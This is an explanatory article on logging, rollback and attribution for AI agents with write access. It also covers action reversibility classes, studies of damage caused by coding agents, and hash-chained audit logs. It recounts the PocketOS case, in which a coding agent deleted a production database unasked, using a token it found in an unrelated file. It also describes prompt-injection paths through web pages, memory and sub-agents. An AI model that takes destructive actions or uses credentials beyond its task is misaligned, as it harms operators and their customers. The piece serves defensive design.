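# Audit, rollback and explanation requirements for AI systems with write access

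## What changes when an AI system can write as well as read?

An AI system has write access when it is allowed to change data or systems, or to cause effects outside them, such as a payment or an email. A read-only assistant can retrieve information and answer questions but has no tool that changes anything. Operating systems and databases have long treated permission to view a record separately from permission to alter it. The distinction began to matter in practice for language models when developers connected them to databases, command lines, payment services and mailboxes. An organisation that grants write access has to decide what it will log, how it will reverse a change, when the system must ask before acting, and what it will tell the people affected. These questions also apply to a read-only assistant, but less seriously, because somebody else still has to act on its answers.

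### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records, lost its live production database on Friday 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it found that its login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, though Crane says nobody had asked it to. It searched for a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data, and deleted the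 production volume. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he wrote that nothing had warned him it could also delete storage. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the token carried the widest access the company grants. He and Crane disagree on whether PocketOS could have had a narrower one. Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab lists kinds that work only within one workspace, project or environment. Neither seems quite wrong, because Crane also wanted limits by operation, so that a token for domains could not delete anything, and Abdelwahab lists such limits only for third-party app logins.

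Railway's programming interface then carried out the command immediately, with no confirmation step. A person who deleted the same volume from Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. According to Crane, who quoted Railway's documentation, Railway also kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too. These problems were not specific to AI. Eleven days earlier, according to the support thread *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), another Railway customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion that way was immediate and permanent.

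Reports conflict on how much data PocketOS lost. Crane wrote his post before any recovery, when he had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, therefore described the data from those three months as permanently lost, and Techzine and HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reported much the same. Later evidence supersedes these reports. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper's stepping in. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" again. No outside party seems to have checked this, so "apparently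 in full", the wording in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), is about right. The known harm is therefore a weekend of disruption, including a Saturday on which rental desks had no record of who was arriving.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface. But the rescue does not mean that Railway can always recover lost data. The thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad, 2026) describes a later customer who destroyed data with a different kind of command, had no backups switched on, and was told that Railway could do nothing.

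### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

A language model produces only text, so it needs software around it, called a harness, to act. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for coding agents, and it is much the same for other agents. The model receives a description of each tool. When it needs one, it outputs a tool call, a structured request such as "update this record", with the record's number and the new value. The harness applies whatever permission rules it has, perhaps asks the user, carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The model then outputs another tool call or a final answer, and the cycle may run hundreds of times in a session.

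Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says an agent's behaviour depends on four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which they run. In the PocketOS case, the model was Claude Opus 4.6, the harness was Cursor, and the agent sent its request to Railway as a typed command. A powerful token in an unrelated file is part of the environment and is easy to overlook. Nobody at PocketOS had meant to give the agent a tool for deleting production storage, but it had one because an agent's write access includes everything allowed by the credentials it can reach.

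A hypothetical retailer's customer-service assistant starts out read-only. It can view accounts and orders and answer customers' questions, but it can only recommend changes to an employee. If it misreads an order and recommends a refund of £400 where £40 is due, the employee has to open the payment system, find the order and type in the amount, and may well notice the mistake. Later the retailer allows the assistant to edit addresses, issue refunds, send emails and delete accounts. The same misreading now produces a tool call, the harness carries it out, and the retailer pays £400. The model is as error-prone as before, but an employee no longer has a chance to catch the error before the refund is paid.

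Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant errs in 1 recommendation out of 100 and the employee catches 7 errors out of 10. Then 10,000 recommendations contain 100 errors, of which 30 become wrong changes. Without the employee, all 100 do, and the retailer would need a model with an error rate of 0.3% rather than 1% to get back to 30. An employee who copies every figure across without reading it catches nothing, so removing that employee makes little difference to accuracy. But even that employee limits how fast errors accumulate, because someone typing refunds one at a time will not misapply a returns policy to 5,000 orders in a morning.

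Leib quotes Crane making the same point a few days after the deletion: "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop". Write access removes that human, and no single mechanism replaces everything the human did. A log lets someone find an error afterwards, and a rollback mechanism lets them undo it. A confirmation prompt, which asks a person to approve or reject an action before it runs, restores human review for selected actions. A notice to the customer alerts the person most likely to spot a wrong address.

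### Five classes of action

How much auditing, rollback support and explanation an action needs depends on what it would take to restore the previous state. The assistant's actions fall into five classes on this basis. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes a similar scheme with four classes, and the last column of the table gives the nearest match.

| Class of action | Example from the retailer's assistant | Getting back to where things stood | Class in Zhai and colleagues |
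|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Looks up where a parcel is | Nothing to undo | Idempotent |
| Draft or staged change | Prepares a new delivery address, which waits for an employee to release it | Discard the draft | None of its own |
| Reversible change | Overwrites the delivery address after saving the old one | Write the old address back | Reversible |
| Compensable change | Pays a refund to a customer's card | Charge the customer again, if they agree; both payments stay on record | Compensable |
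| Irreversible action | Emails one customer's order history to another customer | Nothing will do it | Irreversible |

Drafts deserve their own class because the live data don't change until a person releases the assistant's work. Actions with the same name can belong to different classes. Deleting an account is reversible if the retailer keeps deleted accounts for a month, but irreversible if the record and every copy are erased at once. Railway delayed a deletion made through its dashboard but not the same deletion made through its programming interface, which the agent used.

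Programmers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which makes it safe to repeat when a connection drops. Zhai and colleagues give this property as their formula for idempotent actions, but in words they define the class as actions that leave the outside world unmodified, such as reading a file. Setting a customer's address to 12 Mill Lane and deleting an account both fit the formula, because repeating them changes nothing further, but both modify the outside world. Anyone who applied only the formula would classify a deletion as harmless.

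Classifying an agent's actions by whether they can be undone is meant to support a claim about agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task: "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility." If the agent has only read things, it can follow a new instruction without undoing anything. If it has made reversible changes, it can run the inverse operations. If a compensable action conflicts with the new instruction, some loss is unavoidable however well the agent plans, and if an irreversible action conflicts with it, the agent cannot satisfy the instruction in full. These results follow directly from the definitions, so they are hard to dispute but tell us little about any particular tool. They do imply that a more capable model cannot reduce the losses after the fact, so someone has to change the tools or postpone the steps that cannot be undone.

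Zhai and colleagues also propose a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. The read-only version of the retailer's assistant has a ratio of 1. With the four new tools, and assuming the retailer keeps no copy of a deleted account, only two of the assistant's five tools qualify (order look-up and address editing), so the ratio falls to 0.4. Zhai and colleagues conclude that at least 60% of the actions in an average run of such an agent could not be revised without some loss. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An assistant that looks up fifty orders for every refund it pays takes such actions far less often than its ratio suggests, though each refund is just as risky.

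People also disagree about how to classify familiar actions. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Whether a follow-up helps depends on what the email said. It can correct a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of someone's order history to a stranger. Payments are just as hard to classify. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible, but a retailer that has overpaid a refund can often get the money back by asking.

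### Where reading turns into writing

An AI system with read-only access can still leak data. Suppose the retailer lets its read-only assistant open web pages so that it can check the couriers' tracking sites. To open a page, the harness sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and that address can contain data such as a customer's phone number. An attacker can cause such a leak through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will process, such as a product review or a customer's message. Zhai and colleagues list fetching a web page among the actions that leave the world unmodified. Fetching a page doesn't change it, but the request may disclose data to the site's owner.

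Commands make it even harder to separate reading from writing. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that compiles a project containing a malicious component. A reviewer could not tell from the command's text that, while it runs, the component's script reads the user's secret login key and alters the command-line settings.

Disclosure is also the clearest example of an irreversible effect, even though the agent changes no record. Zhong and colleagues write that a leaked credential "cannot be unread". Its owner can replace it to stop further use, but that does not recover whatever the finder has already copied. Other information, such as a customer's home address, is harder to replace. Controls on such information therefore have to work before the agent reads it. The PocketOS case shows another way reading can lead to writing, since the agent opened a file containing a token that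 gave it power over production storage.

A read-only assistant can also cause harm through a person who acts on its bad advice. If it tells an employee that two accounts are duplicates and the employee deletes the wrong one, the customer is no better off than if the assistant had deleted it directly. The read-only arrangement only gives the employee a chance to catch the error. A tool is therefore better judged by what can happen when it runs than by its label. By that test, a web browser counts as a tool with write access, at least when the assistant can also see private data.

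### How common the problem is

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 998,481 tool calls, drawn at random from outside developers' use of its models. It found that 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

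Anthropic's own model, Claude, assigned the labels from the context of each call, so they describe only how the calls appeared. When Anthropic's researchers checked a portion by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so they treat their estimate of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimate can also miss human involvement, since a developer may have staff who review an agent's work later, out of Anthropic's sight. The researchers also could not separate real deployments from tests. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and agents that make many calls in a row count for more in the sample than agents that make few. A retailer's assistant that pays refunds and writes to customers all day will have a different profile.

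The 0.8% rate of irreversible actions amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. If these actions were spread evenly and independently across all calls, a session of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They surely are not spread evenly, since agents that send email will account for far more of them than agents that edit code. The calculation mainly shows that the rate per call is a poor guide to the rate per task. The figure also leaves out compensable actions, which take money or effort to put right, and it includes irreversible actions that were not mistakes, presumably among them most emails to customers.

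Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 13 harnesses; 205 came from GitHub issue trackers and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the United States' National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classified the 290 reports as 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits that demonstrated a path of attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. To label the reports, they analysed 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, compared its labels with their own on the first 100, and reviewed its output while refining the definitions.

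Their figures on damage come from the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports that lacked the relevant information. Overwriting was the most common harm, at 44%. Agents replaced source files with stubs or emptied them. Deletion made up 39% and included entire drives and home directories, and leaks of secrets made up 17%. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. The damage was unrecoverable in 40% of cases, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Another 31% were easy to fix, and 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups. The researchers then built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

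The study's 40% figure can't be read as the chance that an agent's mistake will be permanent, because its reports were self-selected. A developer who loses ten minutes' work and restores it with one command is less likely to report it than one who loses a dissertation, so the sample probably overstates how often damage is permanent. Silent leaks bias the sample in the opposite direction. In 8% of the cases where the user's awareness was known, the affected user never found out, and those cases became public only because security researchers looked for them. The PocketOS deletion, which happened a month too late for the study, suggests that early reports can be another source of error. Anyone who classified it from Crane's first post would have recorded three months of lost data, but the data was later recovered.

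Calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of sessions, and nobody knows how many the users of those 13 harnesses ran in the two years the reports cover. The 158 confirmed incidents would be alarming out of ten thousand sessions, but a curiosity out of a billion if nearly all incidents came to light. Without session totals, the counts cannot be used to rank products either. Claude Code has the most reports, 97, but it may also have had more users, or users more inclined to complain publicly. Anthropic's sample includes a total, but of tool calls, and it does not record which of them went wrong, so combining the two sources would not produce a rate. Measuring one would require drawing sessions at random and inspecting each for damage, including the great majority that nobody complained about.

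## What should the log of a change record?

Suppose a customer complains that the retailer's read-only assistant gave her the wrong deadline for returning a coat. The retailer can usually work out what happened if the log records who asked and when, which documents and records the assistant retrieved, what it answered, and which version of the model produced the answer. If the retrieved page gave the right deadline, the model misread it. If the page was out of date, the retailer has to correct it. The model version matters because the retailer may have changed models since, and asking the new one the same question would test a different system.

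A read-only assistant mostly produces text, so a log of what it read and wrote captures nearly everything it did. An assistant with write access also changes other systems, such as the customer database, and the conversation alone won't show those changes. The retailer therefore needs an audit log, which records what someone requested, what authorised it and what changed, and is kept outside the assistant's control.

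### What a write adds

The log of an address edit must identify the target, the exact record and field, because a customer may have a billing address and three delivery addresses. It must include the before-image, the value stored just before the change, because the edit overwrites the old address in the database. It must also include the new value, because an employee may edit the same address a week later, and an investigator who had only the before-image and today's address would blame the assistant for the employee's edit.

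The log should also record the authority for the change and any approval. Authority is the rule that allowed the assistant to make the change, and approval is a person's agreement to that particular change. Many changes have authority but no approval. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information from one task to the next, proposes numbering each version of the permissions and recording the number with every event. Suppose an employee approves an £80 refund on Monday, the retailer cuts the assistant's limit to £50 on Tuesday, and the payment goes out on Wednesday. With version numbers in the log, an investigator can see that the employee approved the refund before the limit changed.

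Each intended change needs a unique request identifier. If a connection drops and an assistant receives no reply to a refund request, it may send the request again. When both requests carry the same identifier, the payment service can recognise the repeat, and an investigator sees one refund attempted twice instead of two refunds. The harness should assign the identifier and keep it across retries. An identifier computed from the request's text could change between retries. Ding and colleagues describe agents that word the same request slightly differently after restarting from a saved checkpoint, so the outside service treats it as new.

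After the tool runs, the log should record the tool's result and a separate check of the resulting state. A tool may return "success" when it has only placed the request in a queue, so the harness should read the record back from the database. The log should also include the tool's version. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an audit trail can misrepresent events when a tool's description no longer matches what the tool does. If "close account" used to mark an account as closed and a new version erases it, an entry that reads "close account, success" without the version doesn't show that the account was erased.

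Write access also raises the standard for logging what the agent reads. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) includes a field for each action that records the lineage of its inputs, meaning which earlier text supplied them. In its worked example, an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The page is so long that the harness condenses the conversation and drops a limit the user had set. The agent saves some of the page to its memory, and in a later session it retrieves that memory and takes a prohibited action. An investigator with only the later session's log would see the unauthorised action but not its cause. With lineage, the investigator can trace the action through the memory entry to the page.

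### The link to reversal

The remaining field records how to reverse the change: a command that writes the before-image back, the name of a snapshot (a saved copy of the system's state), or a note that the change can't be reversed. Designers seem to neglect this field. Ding and colleagues classified 435 research works by the operations they cover. Of these, 269 cover retrieving stored information, 200 cover writing it, and 88 cover auditing. Rollback, which means returning data or a system to an earlier state, appears in 27, fewer than any other operation.

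They explain that rollback depends on a handle, an identifier or saved value that links an action to what it changed, and that the system has to record this handle when it acts. The surveyed benchmarks place agents in simulated apps or shops and score whether the agent took the right action, but none scores whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. A payment that completes the task therefore counts as correct even if the system recorded no handle for it.

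The count of 27 is uncertain. In a sample that two people coded independently, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as covering rollback. But a large gap between 269 and 27 would remain even if many works were recoded. The count also combines restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an outside effect such as a payment, and the surveyors believe the last is rarer still. It covers research publications, so it doesn't measure how many commercial products can reverse a change. The coding shows that rollback is rare, but the explanation is the surveyors' own reasoning. That reasoning is hard to dispute for before-images, because later software can't recover an overwritten value that nobody saved.

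### Three accounts of one change

When an AI assistant edits a customer's address, there are three records of the edit: the assistant's message to the customer, the tool call stored by the harness, and the address now in the database. These can differ. The assistant may report an edit without having sent the tool call, or send the right address to the wrong account. The tool may also do more than the call requested, such as changing a billing address stored in the same database record.

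The log should therefore take each account from its own source and never fill in one from another. Ding and colleagues build this rule into a proposed test for agents with persistent memory. The testing software checks for itself whether the agent met each obligation and ignores the agent's claim that it did. This is a design choice, and they don't measure how often agents' claims differ from the facts in practice. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, the model generated the written confession mentioned in the title of Crane's post. That confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, and Railway's records would be much better evidence of what was deleted.

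Here is a complete entry for an address edit by the retailer's assistant. The harness writes most of it before the tool runs, so that if the tool crashes halfway, the log still shows that a change may have happened and how to reverse it.

| Field | Entry | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | CHG-48213, the same on any retry | Before |
| Time of request | 6 May 2026, 14:02:10 UTC | Before |
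| Requested by | Customer C-2291, signed in to the web chat | Before |
| Acting agent | Service assistant 3.4, model version 2026-04 | Before |
| Credential | The assistant's own database account | Before |
| Source of the new value | The customer's fifth message, 14:01:32 | Before |
| Authority | Rule 7, permissions version 12: signed-in customers may change their own delivery address | Before |
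| Approval | Customer pressed "Confirm" at 14:02:09 on a prompt showing both addresses | Before |
| Tool | Address editor, version 2.1 | Before |
| Target | Default delivery address, account C-2291 | Before |
| Before-image | 4 Station Road, Leeds | Before |
| New value requested | 12 Mill Lane, Leeds | Before |
| Means of reversal | Write the before-image back, provided nobody has edited the address since | Before |
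| Tool's result | Success, 14:02:11 | After |
| Resulting state | Harness read the record back at 14:02:12: 12 Mill Lane, Leeds | After |

The assistant's reply to the customer stays in the conversation log, which the request identifier links to the log of the change. If the assistant had only looked up the address, the retailer could have left out most of these rows.

### A proposed common format

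Each company can invent its own log fields, which makes it hard for an outsider to audit agents from several suppliers. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual proposal by one author, from the company CyberSecAI, rather than a draft adopted by an IETF working group. The label "Standards Track" on its first page refers to its intended status. The current version, numbered 01, dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless another replaces it. Internet-Drafts carry a standard notice that they should be cited only as work in progress.

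The format has seven types of record, including tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations to other agents and escalations to a person. Every record contains a time, the agent's identity and version, an outcome, and a field for whether the recording software wrote it before, during or after the action. Sharif added that last field after people who had built software on the first version pointed out that a company could follow it exactly, log everything afterwards, and have no evidence that the agent had ever had to pass a check before acting. The new version requires software to record a refusal before the action would have run. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it also requires a record before any action that moves money or changes outside data, with a second record expected afterwards.

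This is quite thorough as a record of authorisation, but the retailer could not use it to reverse an address edit. The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and replaces them with hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from the data. It has no field for a before-image or a means of reversal. In its worked example, an agent pays out £500 and leaves six records, but the payee appears only within a hash of the payment tool's parameters. An investigator who already suspected a particular payee could hash the same parameters and compare, but nobody could read the name from the log. Sharif allows companies to keep the raw data in a separate system linked by record number, and a company whose agents have write access would have to do so.

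### Whose change was it?

The assistant in the table has its own database account, so nobody will mistake its edits for an employee's. Many agents use a person's credentials instead. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a service through which scientists use coding agents to run computations on shared machines. The agent runs under the scientist's own identity, so it can do only what the scientist is allowed to do, and the facility always knows which user is answerable for a job. However, the scheduler and the audit trail record a job submitted by the agent as one submitted by the scientist. Finding out which of them started it would require another source, for example the service's usage data, which includes the details of tool calls only for users who have agreed to that.

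A log can avoid attributing an agent's action to a person by using two fields, one for the agent that acted and one for the person it acted for. A log that identified callers only by token would have attributed the PocketOS deletion to Crane, because he had created the token.

Attribution gets harder when one agent passes work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the human user through the company operating the system to a main agent, its sub-agents and finally the tool. In one of their examples, a user asks the main agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox. One email contains text asking for a payment. The main agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading, and the finance agent pays, using a valid credential. The payment service's log shows nothing wrong because the payment came from a known caller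 with the right permission. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for cases like this, where nobody can trace an authenticated action to a task a person authorised.

They cite a 2026 industry survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. This suggests that complete tracing is unusual. They also write that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent from about three-quarters of deployments. The figure doesn't support that, because the other 72% would include any organisation that can trace actions in nine of its ten systems.

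Every handover between agents needs its own log entry. Suppose the retailer's assistant passes refunds to a payments agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends logging the task as handed over, where its contents came from, the permissions passed along (say, one refund of up to £50 on one order) and the result. Sharif adds that when agents work in parallel, each needs its own session number, and the parent agent's log must refer to it. Surapani and colleagues note that an existing web standard for recording where data came from already has a suitable relation, "actedOnBehalfOf". An investigator should be able to follow these links from the refund back to the customer who asked for it. If a link is missing, the log can't establish whether the refund was legitimate.

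### What the people did

Even a log with all these fields may show little about the humans involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging system events, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, is not enough where people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to decide or check something. The paper proposes also logging when authority passes between a person and the system, the system's intended and actual roles, when a person exercised oversight, how the person and the system cleared up misunderstandings, and who owned the final decision.

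An entry for the table's approval row, such as "approved by employee 14", is the same whether the employee compared both addresses or clicked within half a second. Recording what the prompt displayed and how long it stayed open would help an investigator tell the difference, although a long delay might only mean that the employee had stepped away.

The paper illustrates its case with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. These examples show that the problem is plausible, but not how common it is. The chatbot only answered questions, so read-only assistants have the same gap. Write access makes it more serious, because a person's approval may be the last check before the system sends a payment.

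### How a hash chain exposes tampering

The log is useful only if nobody has altered it. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash is calculated from that entry and the previous entry's hash. As a toy example, suppose the assistant has paid refunds of £400, £25 and £60. The first should have been £40, and someone wants to hide the mistake. The toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund and keeps the last three digits, starting from a hash of 0.

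| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £400 | 7 × 0 + 400 = 400 | 400 |
| 2 | £25 | 7 × 400 + 25 = 2,825 | 825 |
| 3 | £60 | 7 × 825 + 60 = 5,835 | 835 |

Suppose the culprit changes the first refund to £40. A checker who repeats the calculation gets 40 for entry 1 but finds 400 in the log, which reveals the change. If the culprit also replaces the first hash with 40, the mismatch moves to entry 2, where the calculation now gives 305 but the log has 825. Deleting entry 2 from the original log would also be detected, because entry 3 would then come to 860 instead of 835. To hide the change to the refund, the culprit has to recompute every later hash, which gives 40, 305 and 195. That chain is consistent, so only someone who had recorded the old final hash, 835, somewhere else would notice.

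The toy function is weak, since changing £400 to £1,400 leaves the hash unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same hash. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, each hash covers the previous hash, a sequence number and the entry's contents. A checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break and whether it is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link or an altered entry. The system also supplies its latest hash for the operator to store externally, in a medium that allows additions but not edits. According to the paper, a privileged user could rewrite the entire log undetected without such a copy.

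A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the harness writes £40 when the payment service paid £400, the chain will preserve the wrong figure. To catch either error, the retailer has to compare the log with an independent source, such as the bank's list of refunds.

The chain also doesn't show whether entries are missing from its end. If the culprit removes entry 3, the two remaining entries form a valid chain ending in 825. The outside copy of 835 reveals the removal, but it protects only entries made before the retailer stored it. A retailer that stores the latest hash once an hour can therefore lose up to an hour of entries without a trace. Removed entries can also be mistaken for a crash. Sharif recommends that monitoring software add a closing record marked as crash recovery to any session that ends abruptly, but a session whose last entries someone had removed would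 also appear to have ended abruptly.

### Keeping the agent out of the log

An agent that writes its own log can omit an entry or write a false one, and the chain detects neither. It could also damage the log without intending to deceive, for example by deleting old log files when told to free up disk space. Sharif treats self-written logs as weaker evidence and recommends, for all but the least trusted grades of deployment, that a separate component between the agent and its tools write the records and sign them with its own key. The agent can then affect the log only by acting, which adds an entry.

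The log should be stored in a separate account whose credentials never appear on any machine the agent can read. Denying the agent permission to edit the log is not enough if it can obtain a more powerful credential. A log stored on PocketOS's production volume would have disappeared along with the backups.

Even if the agent cannot alter the log, the company running the agent might. Sharif writes that an independent recording component has "no incentive" to alter records, but in a dispute over a refund, the retailer that operates the component may have one. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), the tracing products that developers commonly use to debug agents are designed on the assumption that the operator is cooperative. That assumption is reasonable for debugging, but much less so when a customer and the retailer disagree about who requested a change. Sharif proposes keeping two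 copies, a searchable one for the operator and an append-only one under a compliance team or outside auditor, and comparing them hourly or daily. A compliance team still works for the retailer, so an outside auditor gives the customer better protection.

### What full logs cost

Logging every write in this detail takes storage and time, and it creates a second collection of private data. Plain entries need little storage. By Sharif's own estimates, an agent that generates 10,000 records a day needs 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression, and hashing and signing add about 2 milliseconds per record. Those figures assume records without raw data. A before-image adds only a few dozen bytes for an address, but for a large file it is as big as the file. Lineage also adds a lot to store and search, because a task with dozens of tool calls and thousands of retrieved documents produces many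 connections.

Surapani and colleagues suggest selective capture, which logs high-risk actions in full and summarizes the rest. The retailer could keep complete entries for refunds and address edits, but record only who asked and which order for an order look-up. However, a read that looks harmless may later turn out to have caused a harmful write, as with the web page that ended up in an agent's memory. A summary should therefore include at least the source of what the agent read and a hash of the content.

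Privacy is the harder objection. A log of address edits is a list of where customers used to live, and engineers or auditors who have no need to use the customer database may be able to read the log. Sharif's solution is to store only hashes. Anyone with a list of the addresses in Leeds could hash each one and look for a match, unless the retailer had mixed in a secret key, so an address could be recovered even if, as the draft states, nobody can reverse a hash. Hashes also can't be used to undo an edit, which requires the old address. The retailer is better off keeping before-images encrypted in a separate store that only a few employees can open.

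The retailer will eventually have to erase some data, which is hard to do in a log designed to resist deletion. Ding and colleagues find the same conflict in the research they survey, because an operator cannot honour a request to be forgotten if the log is strictly unalterable. Sharif proposes replacing the erased record with a marker that contains the original's hash, so that checking programs accept the mismatch. But anyone able to edit the log could use such a marker to remove an inconvenient entry. *aiAuthZ* handles this better because its hashes cover the decisions and a digest of the contents, not the encrypted contents themselves. The operator can therefore erase the contents without breaking the chain, and the chain records the erasure as a new entry.

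Erasing data may also be part of a repair, such as when the retailer removes a false memory that led its assistant to misdirect parcels. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating such an item and recording what came from it before deleting anything, because deletion could destroy the evidence of what went wrong. For ordinary edits, the retailer can set different time limits for different log fields. It might keep the before-image of an address for as long as it is willing to reverse the edit, perhaps 30 days, and keep a record that the edit happened for longer, subject to any legal retention periods. After the 30 days, an investigator could still establish that the assistant changed the address on 6 May and on whose authority, but not what the old address was.

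## How can changes inside an organisation's own systems be reversed?

Once the assistant can edit records, the retailer needs a way to restore the earlier data, and the software that stores the data often doesn't provide one. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares how four common database programs, PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, handle typical agent mistakes such as deleting a table or overwriting many rows at once. Without preparation, none of the four could undo a mistake once the database had committed it (made it permanent).

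Of the 21 mistakes that applied to at least two of the programs, 20 had the same outcome in each. The exception was deleting a table inside a transaction, a group of commands that a database can normally cancel as a whole until it commits them. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table when the transaction was cancelled. MySQL and MariaDB commit automatically before deleting a table, so cancelling did not restore it. Some other databases, including Cassandra and ClickHouse, have a built-in undo for deleted tables.

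The retailer therefore has to prepare before the assistant acts. It can hold changes back (staging), save the state of the whole system (snapshots), save each old value (before-images), or hide deleted records for a while instead of erasing them (soft deletion).

### Staging

To stage an address edit, the assistant puts the proposed address next to the current one in a table of pending edits. An employee compares the two. If the employee accepts the edit, the software checks that the live address is still the one the assistant read, then writes the new one. If the employee rejects it, the software deletes the pending row.

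Staging takes the employee's time and delays the change. If a customer moves house and nobody commits the new address before the afternoon dispatch, the parcel goes to the old one. Staging also doesn't help after someone accepts a wrong change, so the retailer needs another mechanism for that case.

### Snapshots

Copying a whole database or disk for every snapshot would be slow, so many storage systems use copy-on-write. The system copies nothing when it takes the snapshot. When a later command overwrites a block, the system keeps the old block and writes the new one elsewhere. The snapshot takes up little space at first and grows as the live data change. To restore the snapshot, an operator stops new writes, points the system back to the old blocks and restarts it.

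Restoring a snapshot doesn't require knowing what the agent did, so it can undo side effects that the log missed. But it also removes every other change made since the snapshot was taken, including changes worth keeping.

### Undo from before-images

The retailer can reverse individual changes using the before-images that the harness logs. To undo a series of writes, the software goes through the log from newest to oldest and writes each before-image back. The order matters when an agent has changed the same record twice. Suppose it changes an address from 4 Station Road to 12 Mill Lane, and then to 12 Mill Road. The before-images are 4 Station Road and 12 Mill Lane. The software writes back 12 Mill Lane and then 4 Station Road, which restores the original address. If it started with the oldest entry, it would finish on 12 Mill Lane.

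*CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents that work on the same data, builds reversal into every tool. Each tool has a step that saves whatever the reversal will need, a step that makes the change, and a script that reverses it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves its structure and all its rows, so the saved copy is as large as the database. CoAgent clears the saved material when the agent's session commits. That is long enough to settle conflicts between agents that are still working, but a retailer that may discover a mistake a week later has to keep the material longer.

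When a connection drops before the reply arrives, the harness also has to establish whether the write took place. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 workflows and two small open-weight models from the Llama family. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of trials without a fault. When the reply went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Commercial models showed a similar gap. A recovery method that kept a local journal of attempted changes, but had no permission to inspect the remote system, did about as well as retrying blindly (43.9% against 42.8%). A journal written before the call shows only that the agent tried, so the harness also has to read the record back.

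### Soft deletion

Soft deletion leaves a record in place and marks it as deleted. Ordinary searches skip marked records, and a scheduled job erases them after, say, 30 days. Until then, an employee can undo the deletion by clearing the mark. Marking a large record takes much less work than copying it elsewhere before deleting it.

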